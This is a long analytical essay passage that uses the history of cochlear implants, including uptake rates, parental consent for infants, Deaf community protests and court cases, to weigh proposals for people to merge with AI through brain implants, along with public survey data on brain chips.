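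Few people have had chips implanted so far. Sellers estimate that tens of thousands of people have one worldwide. Kevin Warwick, who later had electrodes put into his arm, tried a chip in 1998. The FDA cleared one called VeriChip in 2004 for linking patients to their medical records, but its maker stopped selling it in 2010. Chips were most popular in Sweden, which adopts new technology readily. About 4,000 people there, or one in 2,500, had a chip by 2018 and could use it to open office doors, enter gyms or show a train ticket.

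In 2017 Three Square Market, a vending-machine company in Wisconsin, offered its staff free chip implants, and about 50 of the 80 employees at its headquarters accepted. People may be much more willing to get a chip when their employer pays and their colleagues are getting one too. Legislators worry about this influence. In 2006 Wisconsin made it illegal to require anyone to have a chip, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, and about ten other American states have passed similar laws. These laws allow voluntary implants, so Three Square Market did not break them. They offer less protection against milder pressure, such as making employees without a chip queue at reception.

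The chip's main problem is that it does little. Injecting it takes seconds and rarely causes trouble, but a card or a phone opens the same doors, and the owner can replace either without a needle. Low risk was not enough to make the implant popular when a device outside the body did the same job.

### Thirty users, doubling every year

A simple projection gives a sense of how far brain-computer interfaces have to go. If 30 people have an implant today and the number doubles every d years, then after t years the number of users is

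N(t) = 30 · 2^(t/d)

If the number of users doubled every year, 30 users would become 480 in four years, about a million in 15 and about a billion in 25. Neither cochlear implants nor brain stimulators have sustained growth nearly that fast. The table compares yearly doubling with the average growth rates of those two devices, starting from 30 users in each case.

| Rate of growth | Years to a million users | Years to a billion users |
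|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 15 | 25 |
| As fast as deep brain stimulation, 1987 to 2019 | 28 | 46 |
| As fast as cochlear implants, 1961 to 2022 | 48 | about 80 |

Including the earliest doublings raises the historical rates, since going from two patients to four takes only two operations.

Musk forecasts that AI will overtake people in about five years and that people will no longer be running the world in ten. If the number of Neuralink users doubled every year, there would be about 960 after five years and about 31,000 after ten. Too few people would have implants even under slower forecasts for AI. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and many have shortened their estimates since. Yearly doubling until 2047 would give about 63 million users, less than 1% of humanity.

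Neuralink hopes to grow faster than this at first. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company had told investors it expected to operate on 20,000 people a year by 2031. That would be a major achievement for a company with some 30 users in late 2026, but it is only about 0.1 per cent of the 20 million operations a year needed to reach even 200 million people within ten years.

Operating theatres would run short long before implants reached a billion users. In the last year of the projection, the number of users rises from 500 million to a billion, which would require 500 million brain operations. Thomas Weiser and colleagues estimated that surgeons worldwide performed about 313 million major operations of all kinds in 2012. Neuralink already uses a robot to insert the electrode threads, and Musk wants machines to do the entire procedure in minutes, as they nearly do in laser eye surgery.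 Without that kind of automation, implants could not reach a billion users by 2051, however high the demand.

Exponential projections can be too low as well as too high. Extending the first few years of mobile phone sales would have badly underestimated later sales. Phones were easier to scale up than implants, though, because each implant needs a surgeon to fit it.

### Whether patients are a fair guide

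Nearly all of these users are patients, while merging is meant for everybody. Forecasts for enhancement based on the history of medical implants could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

To medical researchers who look at who accepts treatment now, forecasts of implant use seem more likely to be too optimistic. People put up with a device when it gives them back something they badly miss. Sorkin's figures show that about 10% of Americans with mild hearing loss used a hearing aid, compared with 30% of those with moderate loss, 70% with severe loss and 90% with profound loss. A hearing aid requires no surgery, yet most people who could manage without one did. A person with healthy ears, eyes and hands has even less to gain from an implant than someone with mild hearing loss has from a hearing aid, and faces a far greater risk. Insurers would have no reason to pay for an implant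 in a healthy person, and regulators, who weigh a device's benefits against its harms, would be slower to approve it.

Supporters of merging can reasonably reply that an enhancement implant would have far more candidates. Profoundly deaf people make up about 0.4% of the world's population. If only 2.5% of everyone alive accepted an implant for enhancement, the same low rate that cochlear implants have reached, there would be 200 million users. Many of the barriers would also disappear. Deaf adults often miss out because they are old and no doctor has told them about the implant. A device that made people cleverer would quickly become well known, and people wouldn't need a hearing test to find out whether they qualified.

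Healthy people sometimes choose surgery that restores no lost function, such as the more than a million and a half breast enlargements performed each year. Competition could give them a stronger reason. One person's cochlear implant gives the neighbours no reason to want one, but if a few lawyers or programmers with implants began to do much better than their colleagues, the others might feel they had no choice. Implants could then spread faster than any medical device ever has. But this would require an implant that makes healthy people better at their work, and none is known to exist.

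A device that needs no surgery could spread much faster than implants have. At least several hundred thousand patients in China have used brain-computer interfaces worn outside the head, compared with about 120 who have implants, according to Yicai Global. The larger figure may include people who wore a headset for only a few sessions of therapy, but the gap is too big for that to explain all of it. Deaf people likewise favor hearing aids over cochlear implants. This is a good reason to take Merge Labs' interest in ultrasound seriously. But signals recorded through the skull are faint, so the devices that could reach a billion people soonest are the ones that can do least. ChatGPT, which required only a screen and a keyboard, gained an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its launch in 2022.

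Musk's condition is that everyone who wants an implant can have one, so people who refuse one would not violate it. But they would have to live alongside those who accepted, and the first to accept would not be a random sample of people. Neukam and colleagues found that adults with more money and education were more likely to get a cochlear implant in several countries, including Australia, where public insurance covers everyone. In the United States, people who were not white were more likely than white people to qualify for one but less likely to get it. Early users of an implant for healthy people would probably be richer still, since they would have to pay for the operation themselves.

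## Consent for children

Cochlear implant uptake is highest among children too young to agree to the operation, although adults still outnumber children among users in some countries. Lantos (2012), in *Ethics for the Pediatrician*, reports that 28,400 of the 71,000 Americans with implants in December 2010, or 40%, were children. Parents make the decision for small children.

Surgeons operate so early because a young brain learns to use the implant much better than an older one. If an implant that connected people to AI worked the same way, parents would have to make a similar decision about healthy children.

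### Two sensitive periods

A sensitive period is a stretch of early life in which the brain needs a certain kind of experience to develop normally. Deaf children can miss two of them, one for hearing and one for language.

In early childhood, sound shapes the circuits of the auditory cortex. Researchers can track this by playing sounds to a child and recording the brain's response through electrodes on the scalp. One peak in the response, called P1, usually comes 50 to 150 milliseconds after the sound, and the delay shrinks as a hearing child grows. According to *Speech-Evoked Cortical Auditory Potentials as Biomarkers of Auditory Maturation in Children*, deaf children who receive a cochlear implant by about age three and a half tend to develop more typical responses. After about seven years without sound, the brain seems to have lost most of its ability to adapt.

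The second period, for learning language of any kind, ends between three and five years of age, according to Humphries, Kushalnagar and colleagues in *Global regulatory review needed for cochlear implants*. Children without a firm grasp of some language by then may never become fully fluent in one, and they risk lasting trouble with memory and mathematics. Signed languages have their own grammar and vocabulary and meet this need as well as spoken ones do. A deaf child among fluent signers can therefore develop language normally without hearing anything, but a child learning through speech has to start hearing it soon.

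Studies of children with implants support implanting early. Johanna Nicholas and Ann Geers tested 76 children aged three and a half to four and a half, who had all received an implant by age three. *A Case Study Assessing the Auditory and Speech Development of Four Children* reports that only those implanted before 24 months had reached the spoken language expected at their age. Part of that gap may come from practice, because by the time of the test a child implanted at one had been hearing for about three years, and a child implanted at three for only about one. However, when Nicholas and Geers tested many of the children again at around age ten, those who had received implants earliest were still ahead.

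Researchers can't assign children to early or late surgery at random, and families whose children get implants early may also be better informed or more able to attend therapy, so the exact size of the benefit of early surgery is uncertain. But these differences between families can hardly explain why people who are deaf from early childhood and get their first implant as adults so rarely learn to understand speech through it.

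### From two years to seven months

The FDA first approved cochlear implants for children in 1990, from the age of two. It lowered the limit to 12 months in 2000, nine months in 2020 and seven months in 2025, according to *New Cochlear Implant Candidacy Criteria for Children*. Each limit applies to a particular company's device. The nine-month limit was for Cochlear's (Oehlerking, 2020, *Cochlear receives FDA approval to lower the age of pediatric cochlear implantation*), and MED-EL (2025) says its implant is the only one approved from seven months.

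Some surgeons had been implanting devices in children below the approved age, which American doctors may do at their own discretion. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for the seven-month limit uses hospital records of 209 children who received MED-EL implants between 2005 and 2020. Seventy of them had surgery before their first birthday, and the youngest was three months old.

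MED-EL also followed 38 children from before their operations, 26 of them under a year old. Most were too young for a speech test, so the study counted a child as a success if they scored at least 25, the average for a hearing 12-month-old, on a questionnaire about hearing skills a year after the implant was switched on. Of the 36 children with results, 29 (81%) met this standard. Among the older hospital records, 81 of the 92 children with usable results (88%) met a similar one. The company had to show a success rate above 75%, and only the hospital records included enough children to do so convincingly. More than half of the 209 children in those records had no usable results, so the true rate could be somewhat different.

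Nine of the 38 children had complications from the device or the surgery, and two needed another operation to replace the implant. Babies under a year old fared about as well as older children, although surgeons were more likely to expose the membrane around the brain because a baby's skull is thin. Operations on both ears kept the babies under anaesthetic for more than four hours on average. Many parents would accept these risks for a child who would otherwise not hear speech, but the risks would be much harder to justify for a child who hears well.

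### What parents may decide

The law usually lets parents decide for an infant. In the United States, the Constitution protects the right of fit parents to make medical decisions for their children (Ouellette, 2011, *Hearing the Deaf*). This right has limits. For example, courts have ordered blood transfusions to save the lives of Jehovah's Witnesses' children (Bradfield, 2021, *Hearing Parents' Voices*).

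About 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, who often know little about deafness and depend on doctors' advice. *Bioethics and medical/legal considerations on cochlear implants in children* (Miziara et al., 2015) describes research that found three groups of parents. Some cared most about speech, some worried most about the surgery, and some accepted the advice to implant without question. Other researchers found that consent forms dealt almost entirely with the risks of surgery. Parents could sign such a form without learning how much results vary or how sign language might help their child.

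Some critics would rather delay the implant until the child can choose, because the operation doesn't save lives and it affects which language and community the child grows up with. But a ten-year-old who chose an implant would benefit far less from it than an infant, so parents who wait have largely made the decision already. Bradfield compares early implants to corrective eye operations that work only in childhood, which parents approve without controversy.

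Both sides have borrowed an argument from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who proposed in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". He argued that children have some rights they can use only as adults, such as choosing a career, and that parents can violate these in advance by closing off the options. Feinberg discussed Amish parents who end their children's schooling early, which leaves the children with few choices besides manual work. Supporters of implants argue that growing up deaf without spoken language narrows a child's future in a similar way. The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu adds that giving a child an implant is easier to reverse than withholding one, since "the hearing can easily become deaf" but the deaf can't easily become hearing later in life. Someone who grows up with an implant and dislikes it can take off the processor.

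Opponents reply that surgery closes options too. It can destroy the child's remaining natural hearing, and Humphries and colleagues warn that this may affect whether the child could benefit from a future therapy that regrows hair cells. Savulescu's comparison also leaves out language. An adult who takes off the processor becomes deaf but doesn't gain the fluency of someone who has signed since infancy. If the aim is to keep the most options open, an implant together with sign language from the start seems best. Bradfield, like Miziara and colleagues, favours implants but also sees advantages in learning both signed and spoken language.

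According to Bradfield, Savulescu thinks it is neglect not to give a profoundly deaf child an implant. Savulescu argues that prejudice can't explain all the disadvantages of deafness, because a deaf person in the fairest society would still miss music and voices and fail to hear an approaching tiger. Bradfield agrees that implants usually make deaf children better off, but he doesn't think that refusing one is neglect. He thinks parents should be free to make any decision that is good enough, even if it isn't the best, as long as it doesn't seriously harm the child.

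Bradfield's practical argument is stronger. A blood transfusion works whatever the parents think of it, but a cochlear implant requires years of adjustment, therapy and practice at home. If a court forced the operation on an unwilling family, the child might have the surgery and still not learn to speak. Awkwardly, under this argument the parents who object most fiercely get the most protection, because they are the least likely to help with the therapy.

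Refusing an implant is also easier to defend when the family can offer the child another language. F1000's *A song for the deaf?* (2011) discusses a case report about two deaf brothers with hearing parents. The parents worked as sign language interpreters and had decided to raise the boys in American Sign Language alone, without implants or hearing aids. The report concluded that the ethics of such refusals depend heavily on context. These parents could give their sons fluent signing from the start, which most hearing parents can't. A charge of neglect would be much more plausible against parents who refused an implant and also didn't learn to sign.

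### Lee Larson's sons

In 2002 a court in Michigan had to decide whether to override a mother's refusal of implants for her two deaf sons. Lee Larson, who was deaf herself, was raising the boys, aged three and four according to newspapers, in American Sign Language. The school district's signing programme had no room for them, so they went to a school that taught only through speech, where they could not communicate with staff or other children. Officials there suggested implants. Ouellette writes that Larson looked into the idea and refused, saying her sons could decide when they were older.

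Larson then went away and left the boys with a friend, who apparently abused them. A court found that Larson had neglected them by doing so, and placed them with foster parents who did not use sign language. The boys' court-appointed lawyer, Joseph Tevlin, asked the court to order implants, arguing that the operation was best done before about age four. The state prosecutor supported him and called Larson's refusal medical neglect.

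After five days of testimony, Judge Kathleen Feeney ruled for Larson. *Deaf mom gets the 'no' she wants* (Mcclellan, 2002) quotes her as having "no doubt it would be in their best interest to have implants". But Michigan law left the decision to parents except in an emergency, and Feeney did not think this was one. She also considered that Larson would refuse to take part in the care the boys would need after surgery. She suggested moving them to a programme that taught sign language. In a Boston Globe story reposted by Bridges4Kids (2002), Feeney said she would decide about the surgery herself if Larson lost custody permanently.

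The ruling therefore protected Larson's authority as a parent without endorsing her choice. Ouellette thinks the judge was right about the law and that Tevlin should never have brought the case. Tevlin had a point about timing, since the boys would have got much less from an implant if they had waited until they were old enough to choose. But their more urgent problem was that the adults where they lived and at their school did not use the only language the boys knew, and an implant could not have fixed that quickly.

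### Children without a full language

Language deprivation means growing up without enough access to any language during the years when the brain is best able to learn one. According to Lantos, Harlan Lane and Michael Grodin warned in 1997 that implants could contribute to it. If parents relied on the implant and put off signing, and the implant then worked badly, the child might become fluent in neither English nor American Sign Language. Signing has a sensitive period too, so it becomes harder to learn if parents save it as a fallback. A family can easily spend two or three years finding out that speech isn't coming, and by then much of that period is over.

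Nobody has a good estimate of how often children with implants are deprived of language. The National Association of the Deaf's *Implications of Language Deprivation for Young Deaf* says that perhaps 70% of deaf children are, but it takes the figure from a university magazine. The figure also includes many deaf children without implants, and an implant that works well protects a child from this.

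Many children do well with implants. Bradfield cites research in which 75% of children with implants were in mainstream education by high school, and only 5% needed full-time support in special settings. Humphries and colleagues emphasise the children who do less well, citing one study in which only 60% of children with implants could use a telephone with someone they knew, and another in which about 12% had stopped using their implants within ten years. Some of these children received older devices, at ages that surgeons would now consider late, so today's infants will probably do better on average. But results still vary widely, and doctors can't reliably predict which children will struggle.

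Teaching every deaf child to sign would be an obvious precaution, but audiologists have often advised families to use only speech, to give the child as much practice as possible. The evidence for this advice is mixed. In 2017 Geers and colleagues reported that more than 70% of implanted children whose families did not sign reached age-appropriate spoken language, compared with 39% of those whose families signed for three years or more. But some parents may have kept signing because speech was going badly, and hearing parents who are still learning to sign can't offer a child a full language. In 2014 Kathryn Davidson and colleagues tested five implanted children whose deaf parents had signed with them from birth, and found that their English was about as good as that of hearing children from signing families. Five children are too few to settle the matter, but their results are evidence against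 the idea that signing itself prevents speech.

Humphries and colleagues want the FDA to review its approval of implants for children who are still learning their first language. They argue that the trial behind the 1990 decision poorly represented children who are born deaf, because the children selected for it had been deaf for only a short time and had families committed to speech. Until the review is done, they want manufacturers to warn parents prominently that results vary and that an implant may not be enough for a child to develop language. Manufacturers would also have to say how many people stop using their implants, and encourage parents to offer both a spoken and a signed language.

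The FDA's 2025 approval supports part of this complaint. A questionnaire about hearing skills determined success for most of the infants, and a child can respond well to sound without knowing much language. The FDA summary also lists sign language among the alternatives for people who choose not to have a device, although a child can use both.

### Implants for healthy infants

The case for giving deaf infants cochlear implants may not apply to operating on healthy infants. Human brains evolved to receive sound, so a deaf infant lacks input that the brain needs at a certain age. Nobody knows whether there would be a sensitive period for signals from an AI, which no brain evolved to receive. People can learn to read long after infancy, so an early start might not matter. But the brain would have to learn what the signals meant, as it does with a cochlear implant, and young children might well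 be better at that than adults.

If waiting left a child with a worse connection for life, the argument that waiting is also a choice would apply to every baby. Bradfield quotes Freiman, who asks readers to imagine two schools that differ only in how well they prepare children for college and work. Freiman thinks a parent who chose the worse school would be doing something wrong. This principle applies whether or not a child has a disability. If it obliges parents to accept a cochlear implant for a deaf child, it also obliges them to accept a safe implant that would make a healthy child cleverer.

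Bradfield's own standard of avoiding serious harm gives parents more freedom. A child without an enhancement would have ordinary human abilities, and no court today would call that harm. But if most other children had implants, schools might teach at a pace that only those children could follow. A child without one would then be much like a deaf child in a hearing world, at a disadvantage largely because other people had arranged things to suit themselves. Parents who disliked implants might feel they had to choose them for their children anyway, and each family that did would increase the pressure on the rest.

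Healthy children would have better reasons to wait than deaf children do. They would keep all their natural abilities in the meantime, and later devices would probably be safer. An implant fitted at birth would be 18 years old before its owner could legally consent to it, and replacing it might mean more brain surgery. Savulescu's point about reversibility would also be weaker. A cochlear implant user can take off the processor every night, but someone whose brain had developed around a constant link to an AI might not be able to think well without it.

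Offering the operation to every family would not give every child the same benefit. Lantos cites a study from Cleveland in which poor children were as likely as richer ones to receive a cochlear implant, but had more complications and worse follow-up care.

In November 2025 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that covers headsets as well as implants. It supports medical uses for children and some other uses backed by good evidence, such as helping pupils with learning difficulties. It opposes using neurotechnology to improve the performance of children who have "full health and cognitive function". That would rule out implants for healthy infants, but the exception for learning difficulties could grow if enhanced children became the norm, because unenhanced children might then seem to have learning difficulties.

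The recommendation also asks governments to prohibit direct or indirect pressure on people to use enhancements, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. Governments could stop a school from requiring implants, but they would find it much harder to stop the pressure that competition between families would create, as parents worried that their child was falling behind. The recommendation is not legally binding, and the United States, where Neuralink is based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

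The main trials of implanted brain-computer interfaces have accepted only adults. Neuralink's first study accepted people aged 22 to 75 (the FDA's rules for devices treat anyone under 22 as a child), and the long-running BrainGate trial at American universities accepts people from 18. Children can already receive other brain implants. Since 2003 the FDA has allowed deep brain stimulation from the age of seven for some forms of dystonia, a disorder in which muscle contractions twist the body.

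The first children to receive brain-computer interfaces will probably be children who can't move or speak, because they have the most to gain. Their parents may face the same timing problem as the parents of deaf infants. The people who have used speech implants so far learned to talk before they lost their speech to illness or injury, and the decoders rely on brain activity shaped partly by those years of talking. A child who has never spoken might need an implant early to learn to use it at all, long before they could say whether they wanted one.

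## Resistance from the Deaf community and the wider public

In 1991 the main organisation of deaf Americans asked the FDA to withdraw its approval of cochlear implants for children. According to Christiansen and Leigh's *Children With Cochlear Implants* (2004), Deaf organisations had been grudgingly neutral about implants for adults, but many of their members saw the operation on children as an attack on people like themselves. Their objections went well beyond the risks of surgery, and some would also apply to an implant meant for everyone.

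### The National Association of the Deaf changes its position

The National Association of the Deaf (NAD) set out its case in *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991). Harlan Lane, a hearing psychologist who wrote about deaf history, chaired the task force that prepared it.

The National Association of the Deaf (NAD) thought the science was too weak. The FDA had relied on the manufacturer's data from 200 children, and its own advisers wanted a warning on the packaging that children deaf from birth might get no benefit. NAD saw no evidence that children who became deaf early would learn English better with an implant than with a hearing aid or no device. Nobody had studied how the implant and years of speech training would affect a child's mental health, or whether the child would later fit in among deaf people.

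NAD also objected to how the FDA had reached its decision. The agency had formally consulted ear doctors, speech and hearing scientists, manufacturers and parents, but no organisation of deaf people. If this was an oversight, NAD wrote, it revealed "gross ignorance concerning growing up deaf in America". Deaf adults could have told the FDA that many of these children would sign at school and join the Deaf community with or without an implant, so a hearing test would miss much of what mattered in their lives.

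The most fundamental objection was ethical. NAD described deaf people as a linguistic and cultural minority and argued that society should not alter a child's body to move the child into the majority, even if that would make the child's life easier. It asked hospitals to refuse to operate on children who had become deaf early and wanted deaf leaders to take part in all research on deaf children.

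The scientific objection was reasonable at the time. In a CDC teleconference transcript, *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention* (2001), the hearing researcher Karen Kirk recalled that the first children with implants could understand very little speech by listening alone. Better devices and earlier surgery have since removed much of the basis for this objection, but the FDA was still wrong to leave deaf people out.

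NAD replaced its position in October 2000. In the new statement, which the CDC transcript reproduces, NAD respected parents' right to choose an implant and called the device a tool, "not a cure for deafness". It no longer asked the FDA to withdraw its approval or hospitals to refuse, and it dropped the argument against moving a child into the majority. It still held that parents had reasonable grounds to decline. It also wrote that although doctors might be experts on the inner ear, they were not experts on "the inner lives of deaf children and adults". It wanted families to meet successful deaf adults, with and without implants, before deciding, and to keep signing after the operation.

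Since then NAD has focused its criticism on what happens around the surgery. In *Implications of Language Deprivation* (2023), it asks for every deaf child to have a full language from birth, for deaf adults to be among the first people a family meets after a newborn hearing test, and for states to track whether deaf children reach language milestones. NAD's list of *Position Statements* has a heading for language deprivation but none for cochlear implants, though this doesn't mean NAD has withdrawn its 2000 statement.

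### Protests in France, Britain and Canada

Some of the angriest protests took place in France. Vennetier's *Implantation cochléaire et régulation juridique* (2020) describes Sourds en Colère (the Angry Deaf), a group that formed in 1993 and took its methods from the AIDS activists of Act Up-Paris. That October, its members carried a long banner "against ethnic cleansing" at a demonstration in Lyon, where ear surgeons were holding an information day for parents of deaf children. They also staged scenes in which doctors in bloodstained coats tried to drill into young deaf people's skulls. In Lyon, a young man, Alexis Estève, smashed his implant with a hammer. He had received it at 12, and it had broken down twice. He grew up using only speech and discovered sign language at 17.

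The group wanted surgeons to stop implanting children, but it used a narrower legal argument. Together with other deaf associations and some doctors, it asked the national ethics committee (CCNE) in 1994 to treat these operations as medical experiments, which a 1988 law regulated strictly. The committee's *Opinion on cochlear implants in prelingual deaf children* (1994) rejected the request, partly because the health ministry had already commissioned studies of the results. But the committee shared the protesters' worry about language. Doctors had followed most of the children for less than four years and did not know whether they would learn to speak well, so relying on speech alone could seriously harm the mental development of many of them. The committee recommended that children with implants also learn to sign, and that parents receive information about sign language and deaf associations.

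In Britain, opponents included a major charity run largely for hearing parents. Gregory (2017), in *Cochlear implants and deaf pupils*, recounts that the director of the National Deaf Children's Society wrote in 1988 of a growing consensus against implants for children born deaf. A British child who had lost hearing in an accident received an implant in 1987, but no child born deaf had one until 1993 because of concerns about implanting them. By then the charity had accepted implants as an option for some children. Some deaf people still felt strongly, and someone painted "death to those who kill our deaf children" on the walls of a conference in Nottingham. In 1995 the British Deaf Association still would not recommend implants for children, though it promised to treat anyone who had one as a member of the Deaf community.

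Deaf people in Quebec held marches and rallied outside the provincial parliament in the mid-1990s to demand a moratorium on cochlear implants. *Quand les acquis d'un mouvement social créent les conditions d'un militantisme médical* (Dalle-Nazébi and Lachance, 2009) reports that some deaf people later took jobs as sign language teachers in rehabilitation centres where nobody contested the implant any more. They could help the children there, but their presence seemed to endorse a practice they rejected.

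The Canadian Association of the Deaf does not object to deaf adults choosing implants for themselves, and accepts that the devices may help some of them, especially those who lost their hearing later in life. Its 2015 position focuses on young children, who it says need sign language from infancy whether or not they have an implant. The association also wants more openness about the financial ties between implant companies, health ministries and children's hospitals.

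### The argument from culture

In *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005), the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who is hearing, gives the most careful defence of the idea that implants threaten a culture, a claim that sounds strange to people who think of deafness only as a loss. He argues that much of the disadvantage of deafness comes from how hearing people have arranged society. A deaf person can't use an ordinary telephone but can use a text service as well as anyone, and if everybody learned to sign, deaf and hearing people could talk freely. Deaf people also have their own languages, history, schools, clubs and sporting competitions. Sparrow concludes that they are closer to an ethnic group than to a set of patients with the same diagnosis.

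Most cultures pass from parents to children, but the Deaf community depends on children from hearing families, who usually join through schools and clubs. Suppose that 1,000 deaf children would all join if implants did not exist, and that 900 of them have hearing parents, which is the usual proportion. If 90% of the hearing families choose implants and raise their children without signing, only 90 of those 900 children join. Adding the 100 children of deaf parents gives 190 new signers instead of 1,000. In reality, some deaf children never join and some children with implants do, but decisions made in hearing families can shrink the community even if every deaf family refuses implants.

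The decline would then reinforce itself, because a smaller community has fewer schools, jobs, friends and possible partners to offer, which gives the next family more reason to choose an implant. In *Implants and ethnocide*, Sparrow compares this to a government giving every child of a linguistic minority a "Babel fish", the creature in Douglas Adams's novels that sits in the ear and translates any language. No child would be worse off, yet the minority's language could be gone within a few generations. He calls this ethnocide, the destruction of a people's culture. Lane and Ben Bahan, a deaf scholar of sign language, made a similar case in *Ethics of cochlear implantation in young children* (1998), where they call the Deaf minority the Deaf World.

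Defenders of implants found these arguments inconsistent. In *Ethics of cochlear implantation in young children*, Balkany, Hodges and Goodman complained that Deaf leaders denied that deafness was a disability while supporting disability benefits, and said implants did not work while calling them genocidal. Neither pair of claims is necessarily contradictory. People can need compensation for disadvantages that others have created, and implants can work too badly to give a particular child fluent speech, yet well enough that most parents give up on signing.

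A better reply is that parents have a stronger right than strangers to decide which culture their children join, as Levy (2007) argues in *Must Publicly Funded Research Be Culturally Neutral?* Hearing parents may reasonably fear that a child who grows up in another language will become a little estranged from them. Levy adds that deaf people do badly on several social and economic measures, so the loss of Deaf culture would be sad but not tragic if the children who might have joined it had more opportunities elsewhere. Only his claim about opportunities depends on how well the implant works. The NAD had objected to altering a child's body for the sake of the majority, but it would be at least as hard to justify withholding a useful treatment from a child to keep up a minority's numbers.

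Sparrow largely accepts this. He thinks hearing parents should be free to use an implant that exists, but he objects to governments paying to develop better ones. He argues that a state that wants to be neutral between cultures should not fund the research, because Deaf culture might not survive a perfect implant, while hearing culture would survive without one. Levy answers that a government that refused the money would also be taking a side, because it would keep hearing parents from sharing their culture with their children.

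Sparrow also considers a hypothetical implant that gives perfect hearing. Someone who judges a culture by how many options it offers would probably say every child should have it, and might regard parents who refused as unreasonable or even abusive. But people learn from their own culture which options are worth having. Deaf parents who value a life among signers could sensibly turn down a perfect device, and Sparrow thinks the law should let them. Healthy people could give the same reason for refusing to merge with AI. They might agree that merging would make them more capable and still not want the kind of life it offered.

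### What families did

Most hearing parents chose an implant for their child with little input from deaf people. In 1999 researchers at Gallaudet University, which serves deaf students in Washington, sent a questionnaire to 1,841 American parents of children with implants and received 439 replies. Christiansen and Leigh, who taught there, also interviewed the parents of 62 children with implants. About half of the parents had never met a deaf adult before choosing the implant. Some of those who had found the meetings useful, and one was glad that deaf people were telling families to slow down. Another said that members of the Deaf community had called them child abusers and butchers.

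The families did not abandon signing as completely as opponents had feared. About half of the children signed before the operation and about half still did afterwards, at home and at school. Only 30% had exclusively hearing classmates. Two-thirds of parents were very satisfied with their child's progress, and 62% wished the operation had happened earlier, although parents judged 59% of the children to be behind hearing classmates in reading. These figures probably make the results look better than they were, since only 24% of parents replied and Christiansen and Leigh had trouble finding families with bad experiences. The typical child in the interviews had received an implant at four, often after years of signing that today's infants may not have before theirs.

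Attitudes at Gallaudet were changing too. In a survey there in 2000, 54% of deaf respondents agreed that the university should do more to attract students with implants. But many did not want the university to change its language for these students. When asked whether staff should speak while signing to help students who relied on their voices, 63% of deaf respondents disagreed, compared with 31% of hearing respondents.

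Implants are only part of the reason Deaf schools have declined. The United States began moving disabled children into ordinary schools after a 1975 law, and Nebraska closed its state school for the deaf in 1998, when few children had implants. In Australia, the linguist Trevor Johnston estimated in 2004 that only about 6,500 deaf people used the national sign language, far fewer than earlier estimates, and expected the number to fall. He attributed the decline to ordinary schooling, implants, better medical care and genetic testing. Meanwhile, sign languages have gained status among hearing people. American Sign Language was the third most studied foreign language at American colleges in 2016, after Spanish and French. Hearing students may become interpreters or friends, but they don't replace children who grow up signing.

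### What the resistance achieved

The protests had little lasting effect on the spread of implants. Opposition helped delay by several years the first operation on a British child born deaf, but most eligible British children later received implants. The FDA never withdrew its approval. Deaf opposition may partly explain why uptake is lower among American children, but the poor information that many parents receive is also a cause. Sparrow thinks parents settled the dispute in practice. Deaf organisations could keep opposing the implant and lose touch with most deaf children, or welcome those children and hope they would join.

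Deaf people lost the argument over implants but had more success promoting sign language, though not everywhere. Sweden went furthest, requiring families to establish communication in sign language before their child could have an implant, as Gunilla Preisler and colleagues reported in 2002. At least 90% of eligible Swedish children still got implants, so the requirement evidently didn't put many families off. Denmark had a similar tradition of signing, but a group of young deaf people later occupied an audiology clinic there to protest against doctors who discouraged it. In a statement published by Scoop, *Deaf Youth Invade Audiology Clinic in Denmark*, the protesters said that 98% of deaf Danish children had implants and that most had no access to sign language. They stressed that they were not against implants.

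### What the public thinks of brain chips

Most people who refused to merge with AI would be healthy members of the majority. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked about 10,000 US adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56% thought it would be a bad idea and 31% were unsure. Asked about themselves, 20% said they would definitely or probably want such a chip and 78% said they would not.

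The same people felt very differently about using brain chips for treatment. About 77% favoured using them to help paralysed people move, and 64% favoured using them to treat age-related mental decline. The chips that speed up thinking would be more acceptable to 59% if people could turn the effects on and off, and to 53% if no surgery were necessary. These answers suggest that a device like Merge Labs' hoped-for headset would be more acceptable than Neuralink's implant, and that many people would want a way out of merging.

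Answers depend a good deal on the wording. In 2016 Pew asked about an implant that would greatly improve a healthy person's ability to concentrate and process information, and 32% said they would want it. The fall to 20% may reflect growing unease, but the later question was different. In 2020 the security company Kaspersky reported that 63% of people across 16 countries would consider augmenting their bodies with technology, a category that covers far more than brain implants. Even so, only about a quarter of British respondents were willing.

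These surveys all predate ChatGPT and Neuralink's first human patient, so opinion may have shifted. People also change their minds about medical technology once they see it work. In 1969, a majority of Americans told the pollster Harris that in vitro fertilisation was against God's will. By 1978, the year of the first such birth, most said they would use it if they could not have children otherwise. In less than ten years, NAD went from condemning implants for children to respecting parents who chose them. A brain chip that clearly helped healthy people could win over many of the 78%.

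The 20% who wanted a chip amount to about 50 million American adults, or some fifty times the number of cochlear implants in the world. A company could become very rich with that many customers, but a plan to protect humanity by merging would still leave out four people in five.

### Those who refuse to merge

If merging works as Musk hopes, people who accept an implant will share in the power of AI, and those who refuse will have to trust them. People who refuse could also become a disadvantaged minority, as deaf children without implants might at school. Employers might expect everyone to take instructions directly from an AI, and banks and hospitals might stop offering services at ordinary human speed. As more people got implants, there would be less reason to provide for those without them.

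Others might also feel they owed less help to people who refused implants. Bonnie Tucker, a deaf American law professor, argued in 1998 that once a good implant exists, deafness becomes an "elective disability", and society has less duty to pay for interpreters and other support. This is harsh on people whose implants may not work well, and on adults whose parents made the choice for them. But a government could easily apply the same argument to healthy people who had turned down a free implant, and treat their slower work or lower pay as their own choice.

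People who refused to merge would have some advantages that deaf people lack. At first they would be the majority, with enough votes to ban compulsory implants, as several American states have already done for microchips. They could also pass on their way of life within their families, which the Deaf community mostly cannot do. The Amish have kept apart from much modern technology for generations by doing this. But the Amish depend on a state run by other people to protect them, and a community that refused to merge would similarly need people who had merged to protect it.

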